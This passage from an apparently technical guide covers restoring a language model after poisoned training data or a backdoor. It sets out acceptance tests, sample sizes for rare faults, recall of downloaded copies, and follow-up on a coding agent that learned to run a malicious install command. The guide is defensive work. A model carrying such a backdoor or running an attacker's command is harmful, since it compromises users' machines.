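Judging by its other scores, the original model may not have learned much. On the questions that stayed in training, it gave the correct answers an average probability of only 0.165, compared with 0.880 for the separately trained model. If the original had barely learned the answers, removing some of the questions could hardly change its scores.

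A test can show that the fault is gone from the restored model only if it detects the fault in the faulty model. The team should run the test on a model from before the fault, the faulty model and the restored model, using the same prompts and settings for all three.

### An acceptance procedure

The team should write down its tests and limits before it sees the restored model's results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to relax a limit that the model has just missed.

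| Check | Condition for release | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Replay a short stretch with nothing removed | The complete state matches the saved checkpoint | Look for a missing log entry or a change in the environment |
| Test the removal code | The known-answer tests pass, and no removed item is in the dataset | Correct the code and replay again |
| Test for the original fault | The faulty model shows it, and the restored model stays below the limit | Search for more bad data or an earlier restart point |
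| Regression tests | Important abilities stay within the agreed limits | Find out which ability depended on the removed data, and add vetted data |
| Held-out checks | The model passes the first time | Investigate, then write new checks for the next attempt |

The first check applies only to exact replay. A team that uses an approximate method has to rely more on the later tests, and should say so in the release record.

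The test for the original fault needs enough prompts to detect a rare behaviour. If none of 1,000 independent prompts triggers the fault, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate on similar prompts is below about 0.3%. Repeating each prompt also helps, because a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts. The team should run this test after fine-tuning, since a backdoor from pretraining may stay hidden until then.

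Regression tests compare the restored model with the faulty one to show what the repair has lost. They also compare it with a fixed earlier version, as Lonkar proposes. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point drop is weak evidence of damage.

People who have not seen the removal list should write the held-out checks, using new versions of the trigger and new examples of the unwanted behaviour. The replay team should not use these checks to choose data or settings. Once the team changes the replay in response to a failed check, the existing checks are no longer independent.

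The team should treat a missing test result as a failure. The final record should link the test results to the hash of the released files, because even a late conversion to a lower-precision number format creates a model that nobody has tested.

### Copies that a restore cannot reach

Restoring a model changes only the copies the team controls. For everything else, the team needs compensating actions, such as the emails Retro sent to users who had already seen the wrong output.

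| Copy or effect | Can the team recall it? | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the team's own servers | Yes | Switch all traffic to the restored model, including customers who chose a fixed version |
| Downloaded weights | No | Withdraw the files, publish their hashes and offer a replacement |
| Models others built from them | No | Warn the developers and recommend repeating the work on the restored base |
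| Past answers and actions | No | Identify affected users, explain the fault and help them repair the results |
| Backups, caches and old checkpoints | Yes, if the team can find them | Delete or isolate them, and block their hashes |

Published hashes help people recognise exact copies of the faulty weights, but not copies that someone has compressed or fine-tuned, because those files have different hashes. A behavioural test might identify the altered copies, but if the test contains a backdoor's trigger, publishing it would also show attackers how to use the backdoor. The team can first share the test privately with known operators and give them time to replace the model, then publish a fuller warning.

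Developers who built on the faulty model should check their own lineage records, since their models may have inherited the fault through its weights or data it generated. The team can't check those records for them, but it can publish the affected version numbers, the dates and the kind of data involved.

The model's past actions may need more urgent attention than the model itself. If a coding agent learned to run the malicious installation command from Hu and colleagues' experiment, the restored model may no longer produce the command, but any computer that already ran it could still be under the attacker's control. The team should search its request logs for the attacker's web address, tell the affected customers and help them inspect or rebuild those machines. It therefore has to stop automatic deletion of these logs too.

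Copies inside the organization are easy to overlook. Abdullah X notes that removing examples from the replay dataset does not erase them from backups, caches, original data stores or checkpoints. An old restart script could also load the newest checkpoint from the abandoned branch and put the faulty model back into service. A registry that rejects the hashes of faulty checkpoints would prevent this. Where the law allows, the team should keep one isolated copy of the faulty model to check that later tests can still detect the fault.
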